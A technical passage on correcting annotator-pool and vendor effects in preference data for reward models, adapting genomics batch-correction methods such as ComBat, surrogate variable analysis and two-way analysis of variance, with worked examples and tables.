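Some annotator pools should be the standard because they can spot errors that others miss, as a pharmacist can spot a wrong dose. The same is true of a pool that received the intended instructions when another did not. But the standard will then reflect the chosen pool's tastes as well as its knowledge.

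Weighting suits a developer who accepts the disagreement as legitimate but has to ship one model. In Halpern and colleagues' definition, reward learning estimates the chance that a random member of the target population prefers one response to another. The number of labels from each pool usually reflects prices and availability, so an unweighted dataset represents a population that nobody chose. However, weighting cannot correct errors, so a label based on a misread instruction still counts as a preference.

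### Models that keep the difference

Siththaranjan and colleagues propose reward models that give each response a distribution of scores instead of a single number. In one version, each response has a mean *μ* and a standard deviation *s*, and

P(A preferred to B) = Φ( (*μ*(A) − *μ*(B)) / √( *s*(A)² + *s*(B)² ) )

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. A second version spreads probability over a fixed set of possible scores. A wide distribution indicates that hidden context affects how people judge the response.

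They tested both versions on HH-RLHF without giving the models the criterion, helpfulness or harmlessness, that annotators had used to judge each pair. In the first version, the observed text accounted for 89% of the variation in scores on the helpful data and 77% on the harmless data, but only 53% on the two combined. The combined data mixes two kinds of prompts as well as two criteria, so the drop does not isolate the effect of either.

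They also counted how often each model preferred a harmful answer to a safe one on jailbreak prompts, which people design to trick a chatbot into harmful replies. The "cautious" model in the table is the second version with each response scored at the 1st percentile of its distribution.

| Model | Training data | Prefers the harmful answer | Accuracy on helpfulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single score | Helpful only | 52.4% | 72.6% |
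| Single score | Harmless only | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Single score | Both | 25.1% | 68.2% |
| Distribution, average score | Both | 32.1% | 66.2% |
| Distribution, cautious score | Both | 13.4% | 66.2% |

Learning a distribution did not help by itself, since the distribution's average performed worse than an ordinary score. The improvement came from lowering the scores of contested answers, which amounts to siding with whoever objects. That is sensible for harmful requests, but on a political question it would favour answers that offend nobody.

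Standard reward models give only a weak signal that annotators disagree about a pair. Zhang and colleagues trained one on HelpSteer2's combined ratings, and it predicted an average gap of 1.57 points between responses when annotators agreed on a winner and 1.22 when they disagreed. Their distributional models, trained on every annotator's label, distinguished the two kinds of pairs better, with an AUC 0.16 higher than that of standard models.

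A wide distribution still doesn't show who disagrees. *Personalizing Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Variational Preference Learning* (Poddar, Wan and colleagues, 2024) infers a hidden variable from several choices by the same person and gives it to the reward model. If half the users like detailed answers and half like concise ones, a single reward model for everyone rates the two answers as equally good, while this model can predict each user's choice. It needs to know which labels came from the same annotator, but not who that annotator was.

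Shen, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *MiCRo*, separate subpopulations without annotator identifiers. They prove that if the labels come from groups with different rewards, a single Bradley–Terry model has an error that no amount of data or model capacity can remove. Their alternative is a mixture of *K* rewards:

P(A preferred to B | *x*) = Σ *w*ₖ(*x*) · σ( *r*ₖ(*x*, A) − *r*ₖ(*x*, B) )

The weights *w*ₖ depend on the prompt and add up to 1. After fitting the rewards, the researchers adjusted the network that sets the weights. They used 50 examples per criterion, with the user's criterion written into the prompt. MiCRo then averaged 78.3% accuracy on HelpSteer2, compared with 76.3% for a single reward. On RPR, a dataset whose pairs come with a stated criterion, it reached 82.2%, compared with 65.9%.

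Those "subpopulations" were rating criteria, not groups of people. Shen and colleagues turned each criterion's ratings into separate preference pairs, so that one response could win on correctness and lose on verbosity. They also removed training pairs on which all the criteria agreed. The large gain on RPR is also partly due to a weak baseline. A single reward model trained on HelpSteer2 scored 77.5% on RPR, while one trained on RPR itself scored 65.9%. With HelpSteer2 as training data, MiCRo led by 3.8 points.

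The experiments therefore support keeping known criteria separate, but they do not test whether the method can recover annotator pools. A mixture also does not separate legitimate preferences from errors, since one of its rewards could reflect a minority's taste or a careless vendor's labels. Shen and colleagues recommend auditing each learned reward and switching off any that favour harmful answers.

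### Four cases

**Experts and crowdworkers on medical answers.** Suppose 90% of doctors but only 40% of crowdworkers prefer the answer with the correct dose, because the wrong answer sounds more confident. If crowdworkers supply 80% of the labels, the pooled preference is exactly 50%, and the reward model treats the two answers as equal. Weighting the groups by their share of the population would make this worse, since few people are doctors. The experts should be the standard for the dose, but not automatically for tone or length, on which MultiPref's experts also differed from its crowdworkers. Patients have to read the answer, and doctors may like jargon that patients cannot follow. A single overall label from each group mixes correctness with clarity, so a buyer can instead ask doctors to judge correctness and patients to judge clarity.

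The case for removing a source difference is weakest when the sources are two countries that disagree on a political question. Suppose 70% of annotators in one country and 35% in another prefer the same answer about gun control, and the first country supplied 80% of the labels. In the unweighted data, 63% prefer that answer. Weighting the countries equally gives 52.5%, and a target population with only a fifth of its members in the first country gives 42%, which reverses the result. Removing the country effect by moving both countries to the midpoint of their log-odds gives 53%, almost the same as equal weights, so a developer who does this is implicitly choosing a target population. Keeping both preferences avoids that choice if the developer can serve the countries separately, although Halpern and colleagues warn that tailoring answers to individual users can reinforce the views they already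 hold. Some of the gap may still come from an error, such as a mistranslated guideline, and a false claim in either answer is false under any weighting.

If vendor A told its annotators to choose the shorter of two equally good answers and vendor B omitted the rule by mistake, the buyer knows that B's labels are the wrong ones and can correct them to follow A's rule or collect them again. Weighting the two sets of labels makes no sense, because the guidelines do not represent shares of any population. To check that the guidelines caused the gap, the buyer can give vendor A's guidelines to a random subset of B's annotators and have them label the same pairs as their colleagues. Any gap that remains between this subset and vendor A's annotators must have another cause, such as the people or their training. If the buyer intended the guidelines to differ, as Anthropic did for helpfulness and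 harmlessness, each set of labels is correct for its own objective, and the reward model should keep the sets separate.

An annotator who chooses differently at the end of a ten-hour shift has usually not changed their mind about what makes a good answer. Even if true preferences differ from person to person, these labels depart from the annotator's own, which makes the difference a strong candidate for removal. The team first has to establish that tiredness is the cause. Comparing shifts is not enough, because a night shift may employ different people or receive different prompts. Having the same annotators label the same items both rested and tired would separate fatigue from a difference in taste. Users are sometimes tired too, and a person asking for help at midnight may really want a shorter answer. That is a reason to ask those users what they prefer, rather than infer it from exhausted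 annotators reading somebody else's question.

### What to declare before correcting

The same difference between sources can be an error for one product and a legitimate preference for another, so a team has to state its target before it corrects anything. If it first sees how each correction changes the reward, it can pick whichever reference gives the result it likes.

The declaration has to specify whose preferences the reward model should represent, which can be different people for different criteria. This choice determines the weights and the reference level. The declaration also has to specify the prompts and the generators of the responses, because the mix of alternatives can determine which answer is preferred. Finally, it has to specify which version of the instructions counts as correct, because otherwise nobody can distinguish a broken rule from a difference in taste.

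For a public health assistant, a declaration might read: "Adults in Britain and Ireland, weighted by population; health questions in English, sampled from last quarter's traffic, with answers from the current model; version 3 of the guidelines, with clinicians deciding correctness and members of the public deciding clarity." Under this declaration, clinicians' preference for technical language is a source difference to remove from the clarity labels. If the company later builds a version for hospital staff, that preference becomes part of the target.

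## Correcting for a recorded source

Once a team has declared its target, it can try to remove a source's effect from labels it already has, if the records include each label's source. Genomics researchers have three standard corrections for a known batch. Centring subtracts each batch's average, while two-way analysis of variance estimates batch and group effects together. ComBat also adjusts for differences in noise between batches, using data from thousands of genes to stabilise its estimates.

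### Centring and two-way analysis

Centring replaces each measurement with its distance from the average of its batch:

corrected value = value − average of its batch

Subtracting each batch's average works if every batch contains the same mix of patients and healthy people. If one batch contains mostly patients, its average partly reflects their illness, and subtracting it removes some of the difference the study was meant to measure.

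The same thing happens in the two-vendor example. Vendor A's annotators add 0.6 to the log-odds of choosing the more detailed answer, vendor B's subtract 0.6, and the true gap between medical and casual prompts is 0.8. Suppose the buyer sends A 90% of the medical prompts and 10% of the casual ones, sends B the rest, and buys equal numbers of labels for the two topics. The log-odds for each vendor and topic can stand in for measurements here, since the labels themselves are choices.

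Without correction, medical prompts average 0.9 × 1.4 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 1.28, and casual prompts average 0.1 × 0.6 + 0.9 × (−0.6) = −0.48. The apparent gap is 1.76, more than twice the true one. A Bradley–Terry model trained on the pooled labels would learn almost the same gap, 1.72.

The team centres the data by subtracting each source's average, which is 1.32 for A and −0.52 for B. This leaves 0.08 for A's medical prompts and 0.72 for B's. Medical prompts now average 0.9 × 0.08 + 0.1 × 0.72 = 0.14 and casual prompts average −0.14, so the gap has shrunk to 0.29. Centring overcorrects because it also removes the part of A's high average that came from labelling mostly medical prompts.

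Two-way analysis of variance avoids this by fitting both effects at once:

value = *α* + topic effect + vendor effect + error

It estimates the vendor effect by comparing vendors on the same topic, and the topic effect by comparing topics within the same vendor. The table shows each method's estimate of the topic gap as the split becomes more uneven.

| Medical prompts sent to A / casual prompts sent to A | Uncorrected | Centred by vendor | Vendor and topic fitted together |
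|---|---|---|---|
| 50% / 50% | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| 70% / 30% | 1.28 | 0.67 | 0.80 |
| 90% / 10% | 1.76 | 0.29 | 0.80 |
| 100% / 0% | 2.00 | 0.00 | No unique answer |

Estimating the topic and vendor effects together recovers the true gap between the topics as long as there is some overlap in the topics the vendors cover and the vendors differ by the same amount on both topics. If each vendor covers only one topic, subtracting each vendor's mean removes the whole difference between the topics, including the true gap of 0.80.

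### ComBat

Earlier, the model behind ComBat gave a gene's value in batch *j* as *α* + *aβ* + *γ*ⱼ + *δ*ⱼ*ε*, where *aβ* is the effect of the condition under study, *γ*ⱼ is the batch's shift and *δ*ⱼ multiplies the noise. Ni, Liu and Qin (2022), in *BatMan*, set out how the method uses this model. For each gene, ComBat estimates the base level, the condition's effect and the typical noise *σ*, then standardises every value:

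*z* = (value − *α* − *aβ*) / *σ*

Only the batch effect and random noise should remain in *z*. Within each batch, ComBat uses the gene's average *z* as a first estimate of the shift, and the variance of *z* as a first estimate of the square of the noise factor.

These estimates are unreliable in small batches, so ComBat pulls them towards values typical of the batch. It assumes that a batch's shifts for different genes follow a normal distribution, and it estimates that distribution's mean and variance *τ*² from the genes themselves. Statisticians call this empirical Bayes. For a batch of *n* samples, the result is

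shrunk shift = *ω* · (the gene's own shift) + (1 − *ω*) · (the batch's average shift), where *ω* = *τ*² / (*τ*² + *δ*²/*n*)

Suppose a gene reads 1.5 standard deviations too high in a batch of five samples, while the average gene in that batch reads 0.5 too high. With *τ*² = 0.2 and *δ*² = 1, the weight *ω* is 0.5 and the shrunk shift is 1.0. With 45 samples, *ω* rises to 0.9 and the gene keeps a shift of 1.4. ComBat shrinks the noise factors in a similar way, using an inverse gamma distribution, and then removes both effects:

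corrected value = (*σ* / *δ*ⱼ) · (*z* − *γ*ⱼ) + *α* + *aβ*

Here *γ*ⱼ and *δ*ⱼ are the shrunk estimates, and the shift *γ*ⱼ is on the standardised scale. If the analyst leaves out the condition term *aβ*, ComBat removes part of the group difference, as centring does. If the analyst includes it, ComBat behaves much like two-way analysis of variance.

Shrinkage depends on having many measurements per sample. A scanner that reads too brightly affects thousands of genes, so the other genes help estimate its effect on any one gene. *Extent, impact, and mitigation of batch effects in tumor biomarker studies* points out that this requirement would normally rule out ComBat for a single protein, and that the correction may depend on which other proteins a laboratory measured.

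### False confidence from corrected data

Researchers often correct their data for batch effects in one step, then analyse it in another without accounting for the batches. Nygaard, Rødland and Hovig show in *Methods that remove batch effects while retaining group differences* that this gives the same estimated group difference as a proper two-way analysis but underestimates its uncertainty.

Errors in the estimated batch effects can bias comparisons between groups. Subtracting a slightly wrong estimate shifts every sample in a batch by the same amount. If each batch has the same mix of groups, all groups shift equally and the comparison between them is unaffected. Otherwise, the error shifts one group more than another, and the correction replaces the original batch effect with a new one, usually smaller, that the later analysis ignores.

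The size of the problem follows from the numbers in each batch. If batch *i* contains *n*₁ᵢ samples from one group and *n*₂ᵢ from the other, its contribution to the comparison is

*ν*ᵢ = 1 / (1/*n*₁ᵢ + 1/*n*₂ᵢ)

The true variance of the estimated group difference is *σ*²/*ν*, where *ν* is the sum of these contributions. An analysis that ignores batches uses *σ*²/*ν*₀ instead, where *ν*₀ is the same formula applied to the group totals. The ratio *ν*/*ν*₀ is the effective sample size as a share of the nominal sample size.

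With 1,000 labels per topic and a 90/10 split, each vendor contributes 1 / (1/900 + 1/100) = 90, so *ν* is 180. This is 36% of the nominal figure *ν*₀, which is 500. The 2,000 labels therefore give as precise an estimate of the topic gap as 720 evenly divided ones would. An analyst who overlooks this will report standard errors 40% too small, and a test at the 5% level will have a false positive rate of about 24%.

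Collecting more data under the same split does not help, because the ratio depends only on the proportions. Nygaard and colleagues checked this with random numbers in place of gene measurements. They divided two groups 1:5 and 5:1 between two batches and found the same inflated significance with 12, 120 and 1,200 samples.

They then reanalysed a published comparison of Copaxone, a multiple sclerosis drug, with a generic version. The experiment had 34 samples treated with Copaxone, 11 treated with the generic and 60 with other treatments, spread over 17 chips of six samples each. Several chips held samples from only one of the two drugs. After ComBat correction with treatment preserved, 2,011 genes differed significantly between the drugs, but only 11 did when they instead kept the chip as a term in the final analysis.

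The 2,011 is not the published result, because the original researchers processed the data differently and counted two readings of each sample as separate observations. The true count may not be 11 either, since a design this uneven can also hide real differences.

In a second reanalysis, of data that ComBat's inventors had used to demonstrate it, the count fell from 1,003 genes to 377. The three batches contained 6 treated and 2 control samples, 3 treated and 4 control, and 9 treated and 6 control. The formula gives an effective sample size of 95%, so imbalance alone is unlikely to explain such a large fall. ComBat's variance adjustment may have contributed, and small changes in *p*-values can greatly change the number of genes that pass a cut-off.

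### Keeping the batch in the final analysis

Nygaard and colleagues recommend a balanced design above all. If the design is unbalanced, they recommend including the batch in the final model, which statisticians call one-step correction. This can be awkward when an analysis has several stages or when the final model has no place for a batch term.

*Overcoming the impacts of two-step batch effect correction* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) proposes a fix for such cases, called ComBat+Cor. The analyst corrects the data with ComBat as before, then uses the number of samples in each group and batch to calculate the correlations that the correction has introduced between samples. The final analysis accounts for these correlations with generalised least squares, a form of regression for dependent observations. Because the correction makes the correlation matrix impossible to invert, the method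 also adds a small amount of artificial noise, about 1% in the main tests.

They tested it on simulated data with the layout of a real bladder cancer study. The five batches held 11 cancer samples and 0 controls, 14 and 4, 0 and 4, 0 and 5, and 15 and 4. Three batches contribute nothing to a within-batch comparison, and the effective sample size is 53% of the nominal one. That alone should raise a 5% false-positive rate to about 15%. When the simulated batches differed by shifts but not in noise, the rate for ComBat was 14.6%. The table shows the results when the batches also differed in noise.

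| Method | False positives, small noise differences | True effects found | False positives, large noise differences | True effects found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ComBat, then ordinary analysis | 18.3% | 99.6% | 3.4% | 98.2% |
| One-step | 5.1% | 98.5% | 8.1% | 90.0% |
| ComBat+Cor | 4.8% | 98.6% | 0.6% | 94.0% |

ComBat+Cor fixes the false positives when batches differ slightly in noise, but is too conservative when they differ a lot. One-step correction also performs worse when the differences are large, because the version tested lets batches differ in level but assumes they have equal noise. On the Copaxone data, Li and colleagues found 1,928 significant genes with ComBat and none with ComBat+Cor. They note that other analyses of the same experiment, including mixed-effects models, have found genes that differ.

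Ni and colleagues' method, BatMan, applies the one-step idea to predicting how long cancer patients survive without a relapse. It compares a patient who relapses only with patients from the same batch who had not yet relapsed, so any amount that the batch adds to everyone's risk score cancels. When two patients remain in the comparison, the formula is exactly the Bradley–Terry model, with "relapses first" in place of "preferred". The method was tested in simulations where the model was given the relevant molecules. When batch was unrelated to survival in the test data, BatMan's C-index, the share of comparable pairs of patients ranked correctly, was 0.79 to 0.89 when it compared patients on the same slide. ComBat scored 0.75 to 0.86. When batch was related to survival in the test data, every method scored lower, between 0.57 and 0.77.

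A preference pair already has this protection, but ratings of how strongly an annotator prefers a response do not. *ResponseRank* (2025), a method for learning from preference strength, therefore groups comparisons by annotator. Its MultiPref experiments keep each annotator's comparisons together when drawing smaller training sets, because the grouping fails if most annotators contribute only one or two comparisons.

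Even a careful correction can lose the signal when batch and condition nearly coincide. Du, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Uncovering causal relationships in single-cell omic studies with causarray*, reanalysed an experiment that disabled autism risk genes in developing mouse brains. Batch correlated closely with which gene was disabled. For *Satb2*, a gene with known roles in neuronal development, ComBat identified 1,710 affected genes, but after allowing for multiple testing, these were not concentrated in any known biological process. The paper's own method, causarray, identified 1,638 genes that clustered in processes such as synapse organisation.

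Causarray estimates hidden influences from the data, then combines a model of gene activity with a model of which cells received which change. If the estimated influences capture the confounding, the estimate remains valid even if one of the two models is wrong. But nobody knows the true list of affected genes, so Du and colleagues could judge the methods only by how well their results matched existing biological knowledge.

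### Source terms in the Bradley–Terry model

There appears to be no published use of ComBat on preference labels, so the translation below is a proposal, although researchers have tested several of its parts separately. It puts the source inside the reward model's loss. For a pair labelled by source *s*, with Δ for the chosen response's value minus the rejected one's,

loss = − Σ log σ( *k*ₛ · [ Δ*r* + *w*ₛ · Δ*φ* ] ) + *λ*₁ Σ (log *k*ₛ)² + *λ*₂ Σ |*w*ₛ|²

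The reward *r* is shared by all sources. The scale *k*ₛ measures the source's consistency, *φ* is a list of response features such as detail and formality, and *w*ₛ holds the extra weight that the source puts on each feature. The two penalties pull every source towards the shared reward, and training fits all the parameters together. The model needs no term for a source's generosity, which raises the scores of both responses equally and so cancels when they are compared.

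Preference labels give a practical reason to correct for the source in one step. A label such as "A preferred to B" is not a number, so the source's effect can't be subtracted from it the way a laboratory can subtract 0.6 from a measurement. The correction has to act on the predicted probability instead.

Shejole, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) tested the scale term for individual workers in *Finding the Signal in the Spam*. A reliable worker has a scale of 1, someone who clicks at random has 0, and someone who reverses every answer has −1. Their algorithm alternates between estimating the workers' scales and the items' rewards. They report that it beats existing methods and works even with many careless workers. But it learns one reward for each item in a fixed list, so a reward model would need a neural network instead. *Uncertainty Quantification for Large Language Model Reward Learning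 under Heterogeneous Human Feedback* (2025) lets the scale depend on the annotator's context, which would suit annotators who are consistent about medicine but erratic about law.

Doubling every reward and halving every scale leaves all predictions unchanged. Shejole and colleagues therefore fix the overall size of the rewards and add a prior that keeps the scales moderate. The criterion weights need a similar rule, because a preference for detail that every source shares could be assigned to *r* or to every *w*ₛ. Requiring the weights to average zero across sources assigns it to *r*.

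If a model corrects for each source with only a scale term, it can treat a difference in taste as carelessness. In the two-vendor example, the vendors' log-odds on casual prompts are 0.6 and −0.6. A model without criterion terms can fit both only by giving one vendor a negative scale, as if its annotators were answering backwards. But both vendors favour the detailed answer on medical prompts, so a negative scale would be wrong there.

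Criterion terms also have precedents. Shejole and colleagues describe two earlier models, BARP and FactorBT. In BARP, each evaluator adds a personal bonus to one group of items. In FactorBT, irrelevant features such as screen position sway some workers more than others. *Capturing Individual Human Preferences with Reward Features* (2025) describes a model that learns features shared by all users and gives each user only a short list of weights on them. The same structure would suit vendors, because a small vendor's data is enough to estimate a few extra weights but not a whole model.

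These terms can fit artifacts in the data instead of people's preferences. *Reward Basis Decomposition for Interpreting Preference Heterogeneity* (2026) re-examined LoRe, a method that combines shared reward directions differently for each person. In the data prepared by LoRe's released code, a formatting difference identified the preferred response in every pair, in both the training and test sets. Correcting the formatting lowered held-out accuracy from about 98% to about 59%, no better than the reward model that LoRe started from.

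The penalties also need care, because when sources are confounded with content, whatever a penalty removes from the vendor terms goes back into the shared reward. At the 90/10 split, a penalty that halves the vendors' detail weights from ±0.6 to ±0.3 leaves a topic gap of about 1.28 instead of 0.80. With complete confounding, even a tiny penalty sets the vendor weights to zero, because the unpenalized shared reward can explain everything by itself. The model then learns the uncorrected gap of 2.0, and its training loss doesn't reveal the problem.

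The uneven split also makes the estimated topic gap less precise. With 1,000 labels per topic, its standard error is about 0.16 at the 90/10 split and 0.10 at an even split. Reward models usually come without standard errors, so a team would have to retrain on resampled data to see the loss of precision.

### What ComBat's pooling would correspond to

ComBat uses the other genes to help estimate each gene's batch effect. A correction for vendors can similarly pool information across response features such as formality, lists, humour and detail, but it makes more sense to pull each of a vendor's weights towards zero, the shared preference, than towards their average. A bright scanner raises most genes together, so their average effect is informative, whereas the average of a vendor's feature weights is meaningless because the direction of each feature is arbitrary. Renaming "formality" as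 "informality", for example, reverses the sign of its weight. The data can still show how far a vendor's weights typically are from zero, which sets the strength of the penalty.

Consistency is the exception, because it scales all of a source's weights by the same factor. MultiPref's experts rewarded four traits 84% to 88% as strongly as the crowdworkers did. A single *k*ₛ describes that pattern, so separate weights are needed only for departures from it.

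Estimates can also be pooled across topics. A vendor's extra weight on detail has the same meaning in medical, legal and casual prompts, so the estimate for each topic can shrink towards the vendor's average across topics. This allows the differences between vendors to vary by topic. For a topic that a vendor never labelled, the estimate would be the vendor's average, and the data could not show whether it was right.

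The nearest existing work pools across people. Raj (2026), in *PEBS*, trains one reward model on pooled PRISM pairs, then fits a straight line for each participant:

rating = slope · reward + offset

The method shrinks each person's slope and offset towards the population average, using the same kind of weight *ω* as ComBat. On PRISM's 0–100 scale, the typical error in predicting a new rating was 25.5 points with one line for everyone, 23.7 with a separate unshrunk line for each of 1,394 people, and 23.3 with the shrunk lines.

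Most of this gain came from the offset. Correcting only the offsets reduced the error by 7.5%, compared with 0.7% for only the slopes and 8.6% for both. The offset reflects how generously a person rates, which cancels out in preference pairs. An upward-sloping line also can't change which of two responses scores higher, so accuracy on pairs stayed at 68.3%. On MultiPref, where labels are ordered categories instead of ratings, the method's forecasting formula predicted an 18% gain, but the actual gain was 0.5%. PEBS therefore supports shrinkage for ratings but is weak evidence that shrinkage would improve a model trained on choices.

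Raj also reports that the correction made predictions worse for 28% of participants, and that with only about three ratings per person it did worse than a line common to all participants. Estimates for people with few ratings move furthest towards the average. A small vendor that recruited from an under-represented group would face the same pull towards the majority.

In PRISM, the slopes and offsets were almost unrelated to demographic groups. Of six characteristics tested, only gender had a significant link, and it explained less than 2% of the variation in offsets. If vendors also explain little of the variation, most of it lies between individuals within a vendor. In that case, a team should shrink each annotator's terms towards their vendor's before shrinking the vendors' terms towards the shared reward.

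### Which source setting to use at deployment

The finished reward model scores answers that no vendor will label, so the team has to choose values for *k* and *w*. In the two-vendor example, the topic gap is the same under either vendor's setting, but vendor A's setting would train the language model to write longer casual replies and vendor B's would train it to write shorter ones. This is the same choice of target as before, and the loss function does not determine it.

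Genomics researchers face a milder form of this decision. Standard ComBat adjusts every batch to a common average, so adding a batch changes the corrected values of all the others. Zhang, Jenkins and colleagues introduced a version that leaves one reference batch unchanged and adjusts the rest to match it (*Alternative empirical Bayes models for adjusting for batch effects in genomic studies*, 2018). A medical test developed on the reference batch then stays the same when data from new patients are added.

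Preference data needs the same stability. If the buyer adds a third vendor whose annotators add 0.9 for detail, the average vendor effect rises from 0 to 0.3, and the "neutral" reward starts to favour longer casual answers even though users' preferences haven't changed. Fixing a reference vendor prevents this, but the reward then reflects that vendor's tastes. A team that has declared a target population can instead fix each source's weight in advance.

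The scale *k* has to be chosen separately. A larger *k* acts like a weaker penalty *β* on moving away from the starting model, so setting *k* to 1 for deployment avoids accidentally changing the strength of training.

### A source label, or a model for each source

A simpler option is to include the vendor's name in the reward model's input. To correct for the source, the name must change how the model weighs the text, because a constant added to both responses' scores cancels when they are compared. A neural network can learn such interactions, including ones that no list of features would capture, but it isn't constrained to separate the part of the reward shared across vendors from the part specific to each vendor.

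The model also has no vendor label at deployment. If the team sometimes hides the vendor's name during training and leaves it blank at deployment, the model returns the pooled preference, with its inflated topic gap of about 1.72. Scoring each answer once under every vendor's name and averaging the results would give roughly the correct gap of 0.8, provided the model has learned how each vendor treats its rarer topic.

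The closest evidence on correcting for a recorded source comes from Kobalczyk and van der Schaar's experiment with helpful and harmless objectives. As long as there was some overlap, the model that took the objective as an input did worse on mismatched pairs than models with separate outputs or adversarial training. But two vendors are unlikely to differ as much as two objectives do. *In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling* (2026) studies whether a model can infer a new person's reward from a few of their choices. If that works for pools, a team could give the model some of an unfamiliar vendor's labels instead of the vendor's name.

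Training one reward model per source and averaging their scores keeps the sources fully apart. Guan, Parmigiani and Patil (2019), in *Merging versus Ensembling in Multi-Study Machine Learning*, worked out when this beats training a single model on everything. For linear and ridge regression, merging wins while the studies are similar, and averaging wins once they differ by more than a certain amount. In the simplest case, with one predictor of variance *v* and many studies of *n* samples each, the turning point is

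variance of the true effect between studies = *σ*² / ((*n* − 2) · *v*)

The right side is the variance that a single study's estimate would have from noise alone. Averaging is therefore better when the variance of the true effects across studies exceeds this noise variance. With *n* = 102 and *σ*² = *v* = 1, this happens once the true effects have a standard deviation above 0.1. Large vendors would pass such a threshold easily, but small ones might not. *Deployable Human Preference Alignment in Robotics* (2026) describes separate reward models for individual users as highly unstable when each user supplies few labels, so its method shares most of the network between clusters of users.

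Guan and colleagues compare merging and averaging on uncorrected data. *Batch normalization followed by merging is powerful for phenotype prediction* includes ComBat in a similar comparison on colorectal cancer datasets, training on five and testing on the sixth, and favours normalising the data before merging it. Guan and colleagues' analysis also assumes that the differences between studies are unrelated to what each study sampled, and source confounding violates this assumption. If vendor A never labels casual prompts, the predictions of a model trained on A's labels are guesses for those prompts, and averaging them with the predictions of vendor B's model does not correct for B's taste.

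Differences in how consistently vendors label distort the average too. If vendor A's labels produce score differences of 1.6 where vendor B's produce 0.4, A's model has four times the influence of B's. Putting each model's scores on a common scale before averaging removes that advantage, but it also removes any real difference between the vendors' prompts in how much answer quality varied.

Teams can also change how much each preference pair counts without changing its label. *High-Value Training Data from Noisy, Diverse Sources* (2026) learns weights for pairs from mixed sources so that the reward model does well on a chosen target dataset. This method requires target labels that the team already trusts, and it can't supply data for a combination of vendor and topic that nobody collected.

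### Testing the correction

Accuracy on a random test set is weak evidence of whether any of these corrections has worked. In the two-vendor example at the 90/10 split, a Bradley–Terry model trained on the pooled labels predicts 69.7% of held-out choices correctly, while a model with accurate vendor terms predicts 71.1%. A team could easily attribute that gain to chance.

The pooled and corrected models differ mainly on vendor A's casual prompts, which make up only 5% of the data. The pooled model predicts that people will prefer the shorter answer there and is right 35% of the time, while the corrected model is right 65% of the time. A team should therefore hold out extra pairs from the rare combinations of vendor and prompt type and report accuracy on them separately. These pairs are also the most valuable for training, because the estimate of the vendor effect depends mainly on them, so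 the team may need to collect more for the test.

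## Correcting when the source was not recorded

The corrections described so far require knowing which source produced each label, and many datasets, such as HelpSteer2-Preference and HH-RLHF, lack at least part of that information. Laboratories have the same problem when nobody recorded which machine or reagents were used for a sample. *Removal of unwanted variation in pseudobulk analysis of single-cell RNA sequencing data* describes methods that estimate the unrecorded source from its effects on the data.

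Such methods can be needed even when samples are assigned to groups at random. In *Unifying and Generalizing Methods for Removing Unwanted Variation Based on Negative Controls*, Gerard and Stephens (2017) randomly divided 20 RNA samples into two groups of ten, three times, and tested every gene for a difference each time. There was no real difference to find, so the *p*-values should have been spread evenly between 0 and 1, but in all three divisions they clearly were not. A hidden factor can affect thousands of genes, and if it happens to differ between the groups, it distorts all those tests at once.

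### Surrogate variable analysis

Leek (2014), in *svaseq*, sets out the model behind surrogate variable analysis (SVA). For gene *i* in sample *j*,

value = baselineᵢ + *b*ᵢ · (condition) + *c*ᵢ · (known batch) + *d*ᵢ · *u*ⱼ + noise

Here *u* is the hidden factor and *d* is each gene's sensitivity to it. A single gene is not enough to work out *d* and *u*. But among thousands of genes, some are unrelated to the condition or the known batch, so their *b* and *c* are zero. Subtracting the baseline from those genes leaves only the hidden factor and noise.

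Suppose a laboratory tests two patients and two healthy people, and its machine was warm for one person in each group. Among genes unrelated to the disease, one deviates from its average by +1, −1, +1, −1 across the four samples, and another by +2, −2, +2, −2. The shared pattern (high, low, high, low) is the surrogate variable. The analyst can add it to the final model as if it were a recorded batch, without knowing that temperature caused it.

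The method has to find these genes as it goes. It estimates the probability that the hidden factor affects a gene and the probability that the condition does, then gives the gene the weight

weight = P(hidden factor affects it) · (1 − P(condition affects it))

With probabilities of 0.9 and 0.2, the weight is 0.72. SVA extracts the main pattern from the weighted data, re-estimates the probabilities and repeats both steps. In Leek's simulations, taking the main pattern from all genes without weights gave worse results than no correction, because the pattern included part of the difference between the groups.

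SVA therefore assumes that the hidden factor affects many genes that the condition does not, and that its pattern differs from the condition's. If the machine had been warm for both patients, the hidden pattern would have been high, high, low, low, the same as the disease's. In Leek's simulations, even a partial correlation made the estimated factors slightly inaccurate and the significance tests incorrect.

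SVA can also remove real signal when the design is sound. In *Practical impacts of genomic data “cleaning” on biological discovery using surrogate variable analysis* (2015), Jaffe, Hyde and colleagues applied it to stem cells given different treatments, and listed treatment as the only effect to preserve. One Y-chromosome gene was more than 256 times as active in male cell lines as in female ones, but this difference vanished after they removed the 27 surrogate variables that SVA found. The difference remained when they added sex to the list. Anyone who later searches the cleaned data for an effect that nobody listed may therefore miss it, even if it is real.

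Most preference pairs have only one label, so SVA would need some other repeated measurement. Annotator IDs can provide it if the dataset kept them. A team could compare each annotator's choices with the reward model's predictions, separately for length, formatting and tone, and look for patterns shared across annotators. If half the annotators choose the detailed answer 12 percentage points more often than predicted and the other half 12 points less often, the two groups may come from different vendors, or they may be people with different preferences. In Community Alignment, an estimated 18% of annotators prefer paragraphs to lists. That preference would look like an unwanted factor, and removing it would erase the preference just as SVA erased the difference between the sexes.

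### Negative controls and replicates

Removal of unwanted variation (RUV) uses outside knowledge to choose negative controls, which are genes that the condition should not affect. In RUV-2, the analyst finds the main patterns among the control genes alone, then estimates how strongly every other gene follows them. Leek's supervised version of SVA is similar, and gives each control gene a weight of 1 and every other gene a weight of 0. It gave correct significance tests in the simulation where batch and group were correlated.

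A later version, RUV4, first uses the variation within each group to estimate how sensitive each gene is to the hidden factor. It then uses the control genes to estimate how much the factor differs between the groups. Suppose the control genes read 1 unit higher in patients, and another gene is twice as sensitive to the factor and reads 5 units higher. The method attributes 2 of those 5 units to the hidden factor and 3 to the disease. But if the disease itself raised the control genes, the method would subtract 2 units of real signal.

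*Correcting gene expression data* (Jacob, Gagnon-Bartsch and Speed, 2015) measures the damage from bad controls and from confounding. It studies a harder problem, in which the analyst doesn't know the condition either and subtracts the estimated hidden factor from everything. The simulated data had 100 samples and 10,000 genes, including 100 true controls. The table gives the squared error of the corrected data relative to the size of the true data.

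| Correction | Hidden factor nearly independent of condition | Hidden factor identical to condition |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.67 | 0.68 |
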